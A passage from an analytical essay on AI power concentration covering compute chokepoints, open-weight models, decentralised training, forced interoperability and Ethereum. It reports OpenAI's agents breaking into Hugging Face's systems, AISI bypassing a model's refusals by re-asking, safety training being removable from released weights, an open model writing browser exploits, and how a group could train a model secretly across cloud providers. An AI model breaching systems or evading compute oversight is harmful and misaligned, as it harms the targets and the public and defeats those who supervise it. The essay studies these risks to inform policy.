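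The restraint is real but limited. When Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November 2026, Beijing promised countermeasures. Eight days later it extended its suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January 2027, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. However, both governments have kept the restrictions they consider most important to their armies. China still requires licences for the metals covered by the ban and forbids their export to American military users, and the United States still refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China.

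Mutual dependence also doesn't protect people in either country from their own ruler. A ruler with enough chips and minerals could keep the peace abroad while using AI to remove the checks on his power at home.

### Drones and data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres. Reuters reported the company's confirmation the next day (Rajan, 2026, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE and Bahrain facilities*). Drones hit two sites in the Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon described structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

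Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that banks and payment services lost access to their systems. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March. Press reports described a further strike on 1 April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened American technology companies by name. Amazon did not immediately confirm the strike. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* notes that Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

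Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. This protects well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but much less against an enemy who knows where the sites are and can attack two on the same day.

Distance between regions worked better. Amazon told customers to move their work elsewhere, and those who could move kept their services running. A bank legally required to keep its data in the country may not be able to do that. A frontier AI developer with 100,000 chips in one place can't either, unless it has learned to train across many sites.

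These were ordinary cloud sites, so the strikes are only indirect evidence about the largest AI data centres. But Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became 19 times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of cover. The American sites that hold three quarters of the world's AI computing are much harder for Iran to reach. But they are all subject to one government, so moving computing from the Gulf to Texas makes it less exposed to attack and more exposed to US legal control.

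### National compute

Many governments want AI data centres on their own soil. The EU plans up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. By June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced the programme, nobody had begun to build one. In contrast, about 100,000 chips were installed at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in the second half of 2025.

A national data centre lets a government tax the operator, inspect the building and insist that data stay in the country. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya is still largely foreign infrastructure, and that even a locally owned one needs foreign chips and regular updates to its models.

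Suppose a country rents AI from three American companies. In a crisis, each company has an independent 20% chance of refusing service, and there is a 10% chance that the US government orders all three to stop providing it.

| What the country adds | Chance of losing all access |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.7% |
| Another company under American law, equally reliable | 10.1% |
| A supplier outside American reach that fails half the time | 5.4% |

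The unreliable supplier helps far more, because an American order does not affect it. A local building owned by an American cloud company corresponds to the middle row of the table. A country that owns both the building and the chips is in a better position, because an export ban stops deliveries but leaves installed chips running. Operators replace chips every three to six years, so the country would have time to negotiate or look for other suppliers, whereas a cloud company can close an account in minutes. The country would still fall behind. If the world's total computing power doubles every year, an unchanged data centre's share falls to an eighth of its original level in three years.

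National compute is therefore best seen as a stockpile. It delays the effect of a foreign decision without giving the country a say in it, and it helps only if the country has a model it can run without the developer's permission.

### Coalitions and second suppliers

Countries that cannot build a whole supply chain may still control a part of it that others need. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, Taiwan has TSMC, and Japan makes chemicals and machines that chip factories cannot easily replace. If these governments agreed to respond together if any of them were cut off, they would have a deterrent like China's in rare earths and an independent control point, without building anything new.

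The difficulty is political, because each of these countries depends on American customers and technology, and most rely on American military protection. The failure of INSTEX suggests that their companies would hesitate even if their governments did not. A coalition of middle powers that had only data centres could make only weaker threats. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could cause real losses by taking it offline. But the most important work would probably move to other countries, as Amazon's customers moved theirs in March, so the threat would be effective only when spare capacity was scarce.

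The paper recommends a coalition led by the United States, with sites in Canada, northern Europe, Australia and elsewhere. Spreading the sites out would protect against drones, power shortages and local opposition. The coalition would add a control point only if the partners could refuse an American decision about chips. The paper only hints at such a power when it suggests negotiating export rules with allies instead of imposing them.

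A second supplier offers less protection when both suppliers depend on the same company. Buying Google's chips as well as Nvidia's protects a company against price rises and against a design flaw in either. But TSMC makes both, so a war over Taiwan would stop production of both. Samsung and Intel could replace some of TSMC's output, but they also need ASML's machines.

China is building the closest thing to a separate supply chain for AI chips, from Huawei's designs to its own memory and factories, although the chain still relies partly on older foreign machines. American pressure has done more to create it than any policy of diversification. If it succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to deny the world AI chips, and other countries will be able to choose between two suppliers. Both suppliers would answer to powerful governments, and the Chinese Communist Party faces fewer checks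 on its power than any American president has so far.

### Chokepoints as a means of oversight

If there were many independent chip suppliers, nobody could easily find out who was training what. Compute is easier to supervise than the other things AI needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that it is physical, so governments can track where it is and who owns it, which they cannot do with data. A frontier training run also takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a large town.

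One route to an AI-enabled coup is exclusive access to a much better model than anyone else has. A group that trained such a model in secret would still need chips. If regulators kept a register of each chip's movements from factory to data centre, and operators had to report large customers, somebody outside the group could notice. The American rule of November 2026 already requires data centres to provide some of this information, although its purpose is to keep China out.

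The hair dryers show that such a register would be incomplete, but also that evasion takes effort. Hiding 100,000 chips would be much harder than hiding a few servers.

Such supervision can become a means of exclusion, as it did with SWIFT. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to find terrorists, and about ten years later Western governments used the same hub to cut off a country's banks. The American chip controls also depend on very few people. The president personally approved the sale of the H200, and The Straits Times links the decision to his strong relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Commerce Department issued the rule of November 2026, but the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, according to a note on the rule reported by dpa-AFX.

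The safest design would separate the power to monitor from the power to cut off. Several governments could hold copies of a chip register, because each copy makes it harder for any one of them to hide its own project. An order to cut off a data centre should need the consent of more than one government. This only works if no single government can punish the operator for refusing, as the United States could with SWIFT in 2018. Some proposals would go further and build a remote off-switch into every AI chip, which would make the rules much easier to enforce but carry the same danger as an off-switch for military robots.

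## Open-weight models and AI training spread over many sites

A country that owns a data centre still needs a model that no foreign developer can switch off. An open-weight model meets this need because anyone can download its trained parameters (weights) and keep running them, even if the developer later wants to withdraw them. Downloading a model therefore gives people control over it, as well as the use of AI that a chatbot subscription provides.

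Developers of open-weight models still train them on their own or rented machines before releasing the weights. Some groups have tried to spread out the training as well, by linking computers with many owners over the internet. The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the frontier, while the models trained over the internet are years behind it.

### How far behind the open models are

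The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. On this measure, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch calculated the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

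*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 3 December 2026, using a different combined score. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

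Open models are further behind in cyber attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated company network that takes a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

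The true gap may be larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best systems. Unreleased systems are the more serious problem for power concentration, because a group that wanted exclusive access to a very capable model would have no reason to let outsiders test it.

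### Who publishes the weights

Chinese companies led in open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. They include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model, and Nvidia, Reflection and Amazon have released open models in the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on 3 December, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi.

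Several firms therefore compete to give away strong models, but the leading ones all answer to the Chinese government. If it decided that open release was too dangerous or gave away too much, it could stop most of the supply with one order, much as Egypt's government stopped four internet providers in one night. Nobody could take back the models already published, but they would soon be out of date.

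Companies can also decide on their own to withhold a model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta published its weights in 2024, but the company offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max.

Some open developers may also depend on the closed models they compete with, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyber attacks. A rival can keep up by distillation only while the leader sells access to its best models.

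### What a few months can be worth

In Davidson's scenario, three years of progress happen in four months. Research would be nine times faster than it is now, so a four-month lag would matter much more.

Suppose a closed project automates its research first, the open developers do so four months later, and automation makes research nine times faster for both. By the time the open developers automate theirs, the leader has made 36 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Both then advance equally fast, so the lag stays at four months, but it now separates models that would once have been three years apart. If automation only doubled the pace of research, the same lag would equal eight months of progress at the old pace.

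The calculation assumes that open developers have enough chips to speed up as much as the leader. It also assumes they can still learn from the leader, which would be harder if the leader kept its new models inside the company. But open developers can use their own models for research, and these may be good enough to speed up that research before the leader gets far ahead.

How much power the leader could gain in those months depends on what it wanted to do. Building factories and robots takes years, even with excellent designs, so rivals would have time to catch up, but hacking military machines already in service might take days. A short lag is therefore much better protection against an AI-enabled coup that needs new hardware than against one that needs only software.

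### A model without enough chips

The leading open models are too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so holding it would require more than 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on one such card catch up with the frontier within about a year.

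Occasional use of open-weight models is still cheap because people can rent the hardware. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models of similar ability.

The size of an AI workforce, however, depends on how many chips its owner can use. Anthropic's data centre in New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A city government with 300 such chips could run the same model, but only a thousandth as many copies of it. Most of the world's chips are in American data centres, so many owners of a downloaded model would have to rent machines from companies that could close their accounts.

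Open weights protect people well against being cut off from AI, and some safeguards need little computing power. If plotters hacked the AI system that most officers consult and used it to announce that a coup had succeeded, officers could check the claim with an open model on a server in their barracks, which nobody outside could switch off. But that model could not match the output of a million AI workers loyal to one person, so open weights protect people poorly against a leader who can run far more AI than they can.

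### Misuse of released weights

The company behind a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works for ordinary users, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

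DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that the model helped develop attacks on software without refusing.

Epoch AI tried something closer to a real attack in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the corrected version of the browser, and each fix reveals where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. The experiment shows that criminals could use the model this way, but it did not measure how often they do.

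Defenders can download the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. He says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

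Papadatos is right about the hospital, as the slow installation of updates before the Slammer worm showed. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a company with closed models, so keeping weights secret does not prevent every serious incident. The safeguards on a closed model also protect the public only from its users, not from its owner, who can remove them at will. People worried about ransomware will therefore trust closed models more than people worried about a coup by the head of an AI company will.

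The lag has opposite effects on these two dangers. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. But it also increases the danger of power concentration, because during those months one group has capabilities its rivals lack. For cyber attacks, where defenders can repair the flaws they find, a lag of a few months seems a tolerable compromise if many independent defenders get early access.

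Delaying publication would be a bad compromise for an ability with no good defence. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is correct and some invention would let almost anyone cause mass destruction, publishing a model that could supply it would be a mistake however long the delay. AISI's results cover only cyber attacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them.

Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. A review of open models would be of little use unless it took place before release.

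### How separate sites can train one model

Developers have to train a new model before they can publish it, and this normally requires one large data centre. During training, a program shows the model a batch of text, measures its errors and calculates a small correction to every parameter. When many chips share this work, they have to combine their corrections before continuing, up to several times a second.

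This is practical inside one building but not over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days. The model needs some 235,000 exchanges, so training would take more than 5,000 years.

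Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way round most of this communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train for a long time before it contacts the others:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text, for example for 500 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved and shares these changes.
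4. The sites average the changes, update the common model and start the next round from it.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and two sites move it to 8 and 9. The changes, −2 and −1, average −1.5, so both sites start the next round at 8.5. The actual method also carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into each update. In an experiment with eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training while using 500 times less communication.

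Later projects also shrank the messages. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divided most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change took 2 bits for its approximate size and 12 for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site saved what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes eventually got through. Because the sites communicated only every 30 steps, they sent over 4,000 times less data in total than if they had sent every change in full at every step.

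When sites train copies of a model separately, the copies diverge, and averaging them does not fully correct this. Epoch AI calculates from experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single data centre.

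### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main training runs carried out over the internet. Most of the computation figures are estimates that assume six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data.

| Run | Parameters | Participating sites | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 at once, with 112 chips | 6 × 10^22 |
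| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | More than 800 | Not comparable, since it improved an existing model |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved participants only | About 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in total | About 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | About 3 × 10^22 |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with 100 steps between exchanges. For INTELLECT-2, it took an existing model and improved its reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. This suits a scattered network because making the attempts takes much of the computing power but little communication. The sites could also use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised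 setting.

Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind. The sites computed for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged changes to the model for only 70 seconds. The finished model scored 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is a respectable result for training over ordinary internet connections, but Meta had released Llama 2 almost three years earlier. Consilience scored 24% in the same comparison, about what guessing would achieve.

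Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, could join the Covenant run. To guard against careless or dishonest participants, a validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model. It also checked that the contribution improved the model more on the participant's own share of the text than on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's work. The run limited unusually large changes so that no participant could dominate the average.

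These checks protected the model from its contributors, who still depended on a few shared systems. The validator chose whose work counted, Cloudflare stored the files they exchanged, and a blockchain network called Bittensor coordinated and paid them. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026 and called it "decentralization theatre". Covenant AI accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over the network and suspending payments. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them.

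Whoever was right, the dispute could not affect people who had already downloaded the model, because Covenant AI had published the weights under an open licence.

The developers of Pluralis-8B spread control in a different way, by dividing the model among the participants (*Agora*, 2026). Each computer held only a part and passed its results to the next, so participants could use ordinary gaming cards, and none of them ever had all the weights. If such a network kept its model divided, no single member could take the whole model. But nobody could run it alone either, so every user would depend on enough of the others staying connected.

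### How far the method can grow

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Computation for the largest internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

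Epoch AI doubts that they will. It thinks engineers can solve the communication problem by combining existing ways of saving bandwidth. The harder problem is persuading enough people to contribute chips, and two earlier networks suggest how many might.

- **Folding@home.** Volunteers in this project lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network could have carried out about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI needed for GPT-4 in 2023.
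- **Bitcoin.** The people who run this currency's network have bought about $30 billion worth of equipment because it earns them money. The same sum would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

These examples suggest that the networks of 2025 could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The upper end would have been enough to train a frontier model in 2025, but frontier training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 3 × 10^29 operations by mid-2029, a hundred times more than the Bitcoin-sized network could manage with 2025 chips. Epoch AI therefore does not expect training over the internet to catch up this decade.

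The upper estimate also depends on how contributors are paid. Bitcoin rewards them with coins they can sell, but a network that gives its model away has to find another way to pay them. Training over the internet is currently a weak fallback for weights published by companies. If every company stopped publishing them tomorrow, people could still train new models together, but those models would resemble the ones from 2023.

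### One company with many sites

The need for electricity gives large AI companies their own reason to spread out training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place but easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first.

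Such a system would survive a power cut or a drone strike better than a single data centre, but like a Baran mesh with one owner, it would be no harder to control. Linking a dozen sites could even concentrate power further, because a company that can combine them is no longer limited by one site's electricity supply. Training over the internet does divide ownership, which linking data centres does not, but it has few chips by comparison.

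### Supervising scattered training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres give governments a convenient way to supervise AI, since they are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. Spreading training over linked sites with one owner does not change this much, because each site is still a huge building with its own power supply, and inspectors could look for the dedicated cables between them.

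A network of small contributors is much harder to supervise. A law that required operators to report every customer using more than 10,000 chips would miss a training run on 20,000 chips if 2,500 participants supplied eight each. The chip register discussed earlier would help, because it counts chips wherever they are, but it would probably leave out the gaming cards that made up most of the Pluralis network. Epoch AI concludes that regulation that relies on large data centres cannot reach models small enough for such networks to train.

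Today that size is far below the frontier. Plotters also could not train a secret model on a public network, because they would have to recruit openly. The Covenant-72B project, for example, recruited strangers, recorded its participants on a public blockchain and let all of them see where the others' files were.

A rich group could, however, use the same methods to train a model in secret, by renting medium-sized clusters from eight cloud companies under eight names and exchanging updates over ordinary connections. By Epoch AI's figures, this would require about 50% more computation. Each provider would see one unremarkable customer, and only someone who could compare all eight sets of records would notice the pattern.

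Regulators could lower the reporting threshold and require cloud companies to identify who really pays for an account. This would bring many universities and small firms under supervision, including some of the open developers who might otherwise keep a leading developer in check. It would also let the agency holding the combined records see nearly everyone's AI research, so the case for sharing copies of those records among several governments grows stronger as training spreads to more sites.

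## Ethereum and proposals to force the spread of technology

Open-weight models spread control only while companies choose to publish them. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin argues that societies should not depend on that choice. He wants laws and engineering that force powerful organisations to share their technology, so that no government, company or mob grows too strong for everyone else to resist.

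He begins by arguing that an organisation with twice its rival's resources can usually make more than twice the progress, because it spreads the fixed costs of research and factories over more output. He says two things used to offset this advantage. Distance and the difficulty of coordinating many people weakened large organisations, as they did large empires, and knowledge leaked to rivals when workers changed jobs or competitors took products apart to see how they worked.

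Buterin thinks both effects have faded. Software lets a headquarters direct thousands of branches, and AI could let it use local knowledge that only people on the spot used to have. Products still spread quickly, but their makers now keep control of them. In 2022 Russian soldiers stole farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and found that somebody had locked it remotely. A machine that a farmer has bought legally can have the same lock.

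### A lead that grows by one per cent a year

In Buterin's example, one side starts with twice the other's resources and, because of its size, has 2.02 times as much a year later. If the ratio keeps growing by 1% a year, it reaches 2 × 1.01^70, or about 4, after 70 years.

Now suppose that the follower also learns from the leader, and closes a fixed share c of the gap each year. If r is this year's ratio, then

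next year's ratio = 1 + (1 − c)(1.01r − 1)

| Share of the gap closed each year | Ratio after 70 years |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.1 |

When the leader grows slowly, a little imitation is enough to stop its relative lead from widening. Closing 2% of the gap each year keeps the ratio between leader and follower at its starting level, and closing 5% removes most of the lead within a lifetime.

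But the result depends heavily on the leader's pace. If the ratio would otherwise grow by 50% a year, the follower has to close half the gap every year to stay at 2:1. Laws that take several years to pass and several more to enforce might restrain an industrial giant, but they would come too late to restrain an AI project that gained years of progress in a few months.

### The legal state of five remedies

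Buterin discusses several ways to speed up imitation, and their legal status varies a great deal.

Common standards are the most secure of these proposals. The European Union has required USB-C charging ports on new phones since December 2024 and on new laptops since April 2026. Any company can now sell a charger that fits, but the rule doesn't spread the knowledge needed to build a phone.

Compulsory technology transfer spreads much more knowledge. From 2004, foreign companies such as Siemens and Kawasaki shared high-speed train technology with Chinese manufacturers in return for access to the market. Only a government with a very large market can strike such bargains. In this case the result was a new giant, as the manufacturers later merged into the state-owned CRRC, which is now the world's largest maker of trains. Since January 2020 Chinese law has forbidden officials to force foreign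 investors to hand over technology, although foreign companies still complain of informal pressure.

Limits on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor, let employees take their knowledge to other companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a nationwide ban in 2024. According to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), it would have ended thirty million existing contracts. A Texas court struck the ban down before it took effect, and the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals on 5 September 2025, almost four months before Buterin's essay. In February 2026 the agency removed the ban from the federal code through *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). State law again governs non-compete clauses, and the FTC pursues individual employers, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete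 Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions*.

The federal failure to ban noncompete clauses matters less for AI than it seems, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which has refused to enforce most such clauses since the nineteenth century. This left former OpenAI employees free to found Anthropic in 2021. Free movement of staff helped turn one leading company into two, but it has not stopped a handful of companies from dominating the field.

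A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a changed version must publish its source code on the same terms. Courts in Germany, France and the United States have upheld such licences. Under the most common one, the GPL, cloud companies can change a program and run it on their own servers without publishing the changes, because they are not distributing it. A stricter licence, the AGPL, closes this gap for authors who choose it. Copyleft may not work for AI weights, because it relies on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers numbers that a machine calculated.

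Connecting to a platform without its owner's permission has the weakest legal protection. In December 2023 a small company, Beeper, found a way to send messages from Android phones through Apple's iMessage, and Apple blocked it within days. EU law allows programmers to reverse-engineer software when that is necessary to make another program work with it. In the United States, courts have been more willing to let companies collect public web pages than to let them enter users' accounts after the platform has told them to stop. Amazon relied on this kind of argument in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. If platforms win such cases, they can decide whose AI agents their customers may use.

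### What Europe's rules have changed

The EU's Digital Markets Act is the largest test so far of forced interoperability, which means requiring a company to make its products work with those of its competitors. It applies to 23 services of seven companies, most of which had to comply from March 2024. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the law was fit for purpose and did not need revision. However, the Commission was reviewing a law that it enforces itself, with only two years of evidence.

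Their more detailed *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports mixed results. The law gives other companies the right to request access to phone or computer features that the maker had reserved for itself. Apple received 102 such requests between May and December 2025, and its next compliance report listed solutions for 22. Google had received 57 by March 2026 and had released no solutions. BirdyChat and Haiket were still the only services connected to WhatsApp, though several others had shown interest. Calls between services are not required to work until 2027.

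Browsers did better, because the law requires Apple and Google to show users a list of alternatives. Mozilla reported that daily users of Firefox on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France, and the small browser Aloha reported 250% more new users. Both companies chose which figures to publish, and large percentage increases are easier to achieve from a small base.

Many people also used their new right to refuse when a company asked to combine their data from different services, with more than 45% refusing at some companies. But only thousands of people across the EU had used the new tools for moving their data to another service, and about 40 companies had connected to these tools. People take up a right quickly when it appears as a question on the screen, but slowly if at all when a competitor must first write software and find customers for it.

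Enforcement has been slow too. The Commission opened seven cases over possible breaches of the rules. It closed one after Apple changed its practices, and it fined Apple and Meta in two others. Both companies are contesting the fines. The other four cases were still open in April 2026.

The Commission is now applying the law to AI. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify which Android features Google must open to competing AI services on the same terms as its own Gemini. Its page *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* reports that it has since sent Google draft measures. Opening these features could keep Google from using Android phones to push out other assistants, but it would not show competitors how to build Gemini. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports broad support for bringing cloud services under the law and comparatively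 little for making social networks interoperable.

Another law, the EU Data Act, limits what cloud companies can charge customers who leave. Until 12 January 2027 a provider may charge a departing customer only what the move costs it, and after that date it may charge nothing, including for transferring the data out. Penalties for ending a contract early may still be allowed, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Computer Weekly reported that Google already offers free transfers between its cloud and others. IBM chose to charge European customers at cost but did not extend this to British ones, according to the UK government's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. The law has clearly changed prices, but it may change behaviour much less, because a customer who has built its software around one company's tools must rewrite it before moving, and that often costs more than the transfer.

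### Why the power to leave matters

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, offer a reason to care about switching even if few people do it. In their model, the members of a group share a fixed cost κ, so each of m members pays κ/m. A leader makes the decisions and can exploit a member for private gain. If the victim leaves, the leader's own share of the cost rises by

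κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ/[m(m − 1)]

In a group of two this is half of κ, but in a group of 100 it is about a ten-thousandth. The larger the group, the less its leader minds losing someone. The threat of leaving therefore keeps a leader honest only while

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L ÷ [d(1 − δ^L)]

Here α is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves, d is the leader's gain per round from exploiting one member, L is the number of rounds members must stay, and δ is the chance after each round that the game continues.

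Suppose the cost is 100 per round, exploiting a member gains the leader 1, half of the victims leave, and δ is 0.9. If members can leave after every round, a group can have up to 21 members before the leader starts to exploit them. If they can leave only every ten rounds, the limit is five. Thirty people would need at least two groups in the first case, and six in the second, for every group to be run fairly. This supports polycentrism, an order with several centres of power, none of which commands the rest. Exit fees and long contracts act like a larger L, so banning them makes bigger companies tolerable.

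Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had 30 AI agents play the game in ten simulations, using two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Several groups formed repeatedly but did not last. Agents joined the larger groups to save money, then left to form new ones after leaders exploited them. Sol began exploiting members more often than Luna did in the same situations.

The formula assumes that a leader cannot replace a member who leaves. One departure matters even less to a cloud company that signs up new customers every day. Customers leaving together would matter more, but the formula doesn't account for that either.

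### What Ethereum disperses

People built Ethereum, the blockchain that Buterin helped to found, specifically so that nobody could take it over. In *The Ethereum Foundation's Vision*, Miyaguchi and Buterin (2025) describe Ethereum's decentralisation as social and structural as well as technical. When the foundation announced a new mandate in March 2026, Buterin said the aim was that no one's "victory in cyberspace can be total" (quoted by Blockchain Commons).

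Thousands of computers keep identical copies of Ethereum's record of payments and programs. A participant who deposits at least 32 ether, the system's currency, can become a validator and help extend the record. Every 12 seconds, one validator proposes a block of new transactions and others vote on it. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of all deposits have supported it.

Anyone with more than a third of the deposits can stop blocks from becoming final, and anyone with more than half can keep chosen transactions out indefinitely. But even a large majority cannot spend another person's ether, because every computer on the network checks each block against the rules and rejects any that breaks them, whoever signed it. Users can also agree to continue with a copy of the record that excludes an attacker's deposit.

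Concentration has returned in the services around this design.

| Layer | Largest share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Lido, a pool for people who don't run a validator themselves | About 24% in late 2025, down from almost a third in 2023 |
| Software that votes on blocks | Lighthouse | Just over half in December 2025 |
| Software that runs transactions | Geth | Over 80% in January 2024, roughly half by late 2025 |
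| Block building | Beaverbuild and Titan, two specialised firms | Almost 90% of blocks in October 2024 |

The share of validators using each program matters most for accidents. In December 2025 a flaw in Prysm, which perhaps a fifth of validators used, cut participation in voting to about 75%. Blocks still became final because participation stayed above the required two thirds. They would not have if the flaw had been in Lighthouse, which more validators used. Ethereum has several independent teams writing separate versions of the software to limit the damage from such flaws. Geer and colleagues wanted the same diversity for operating systems.

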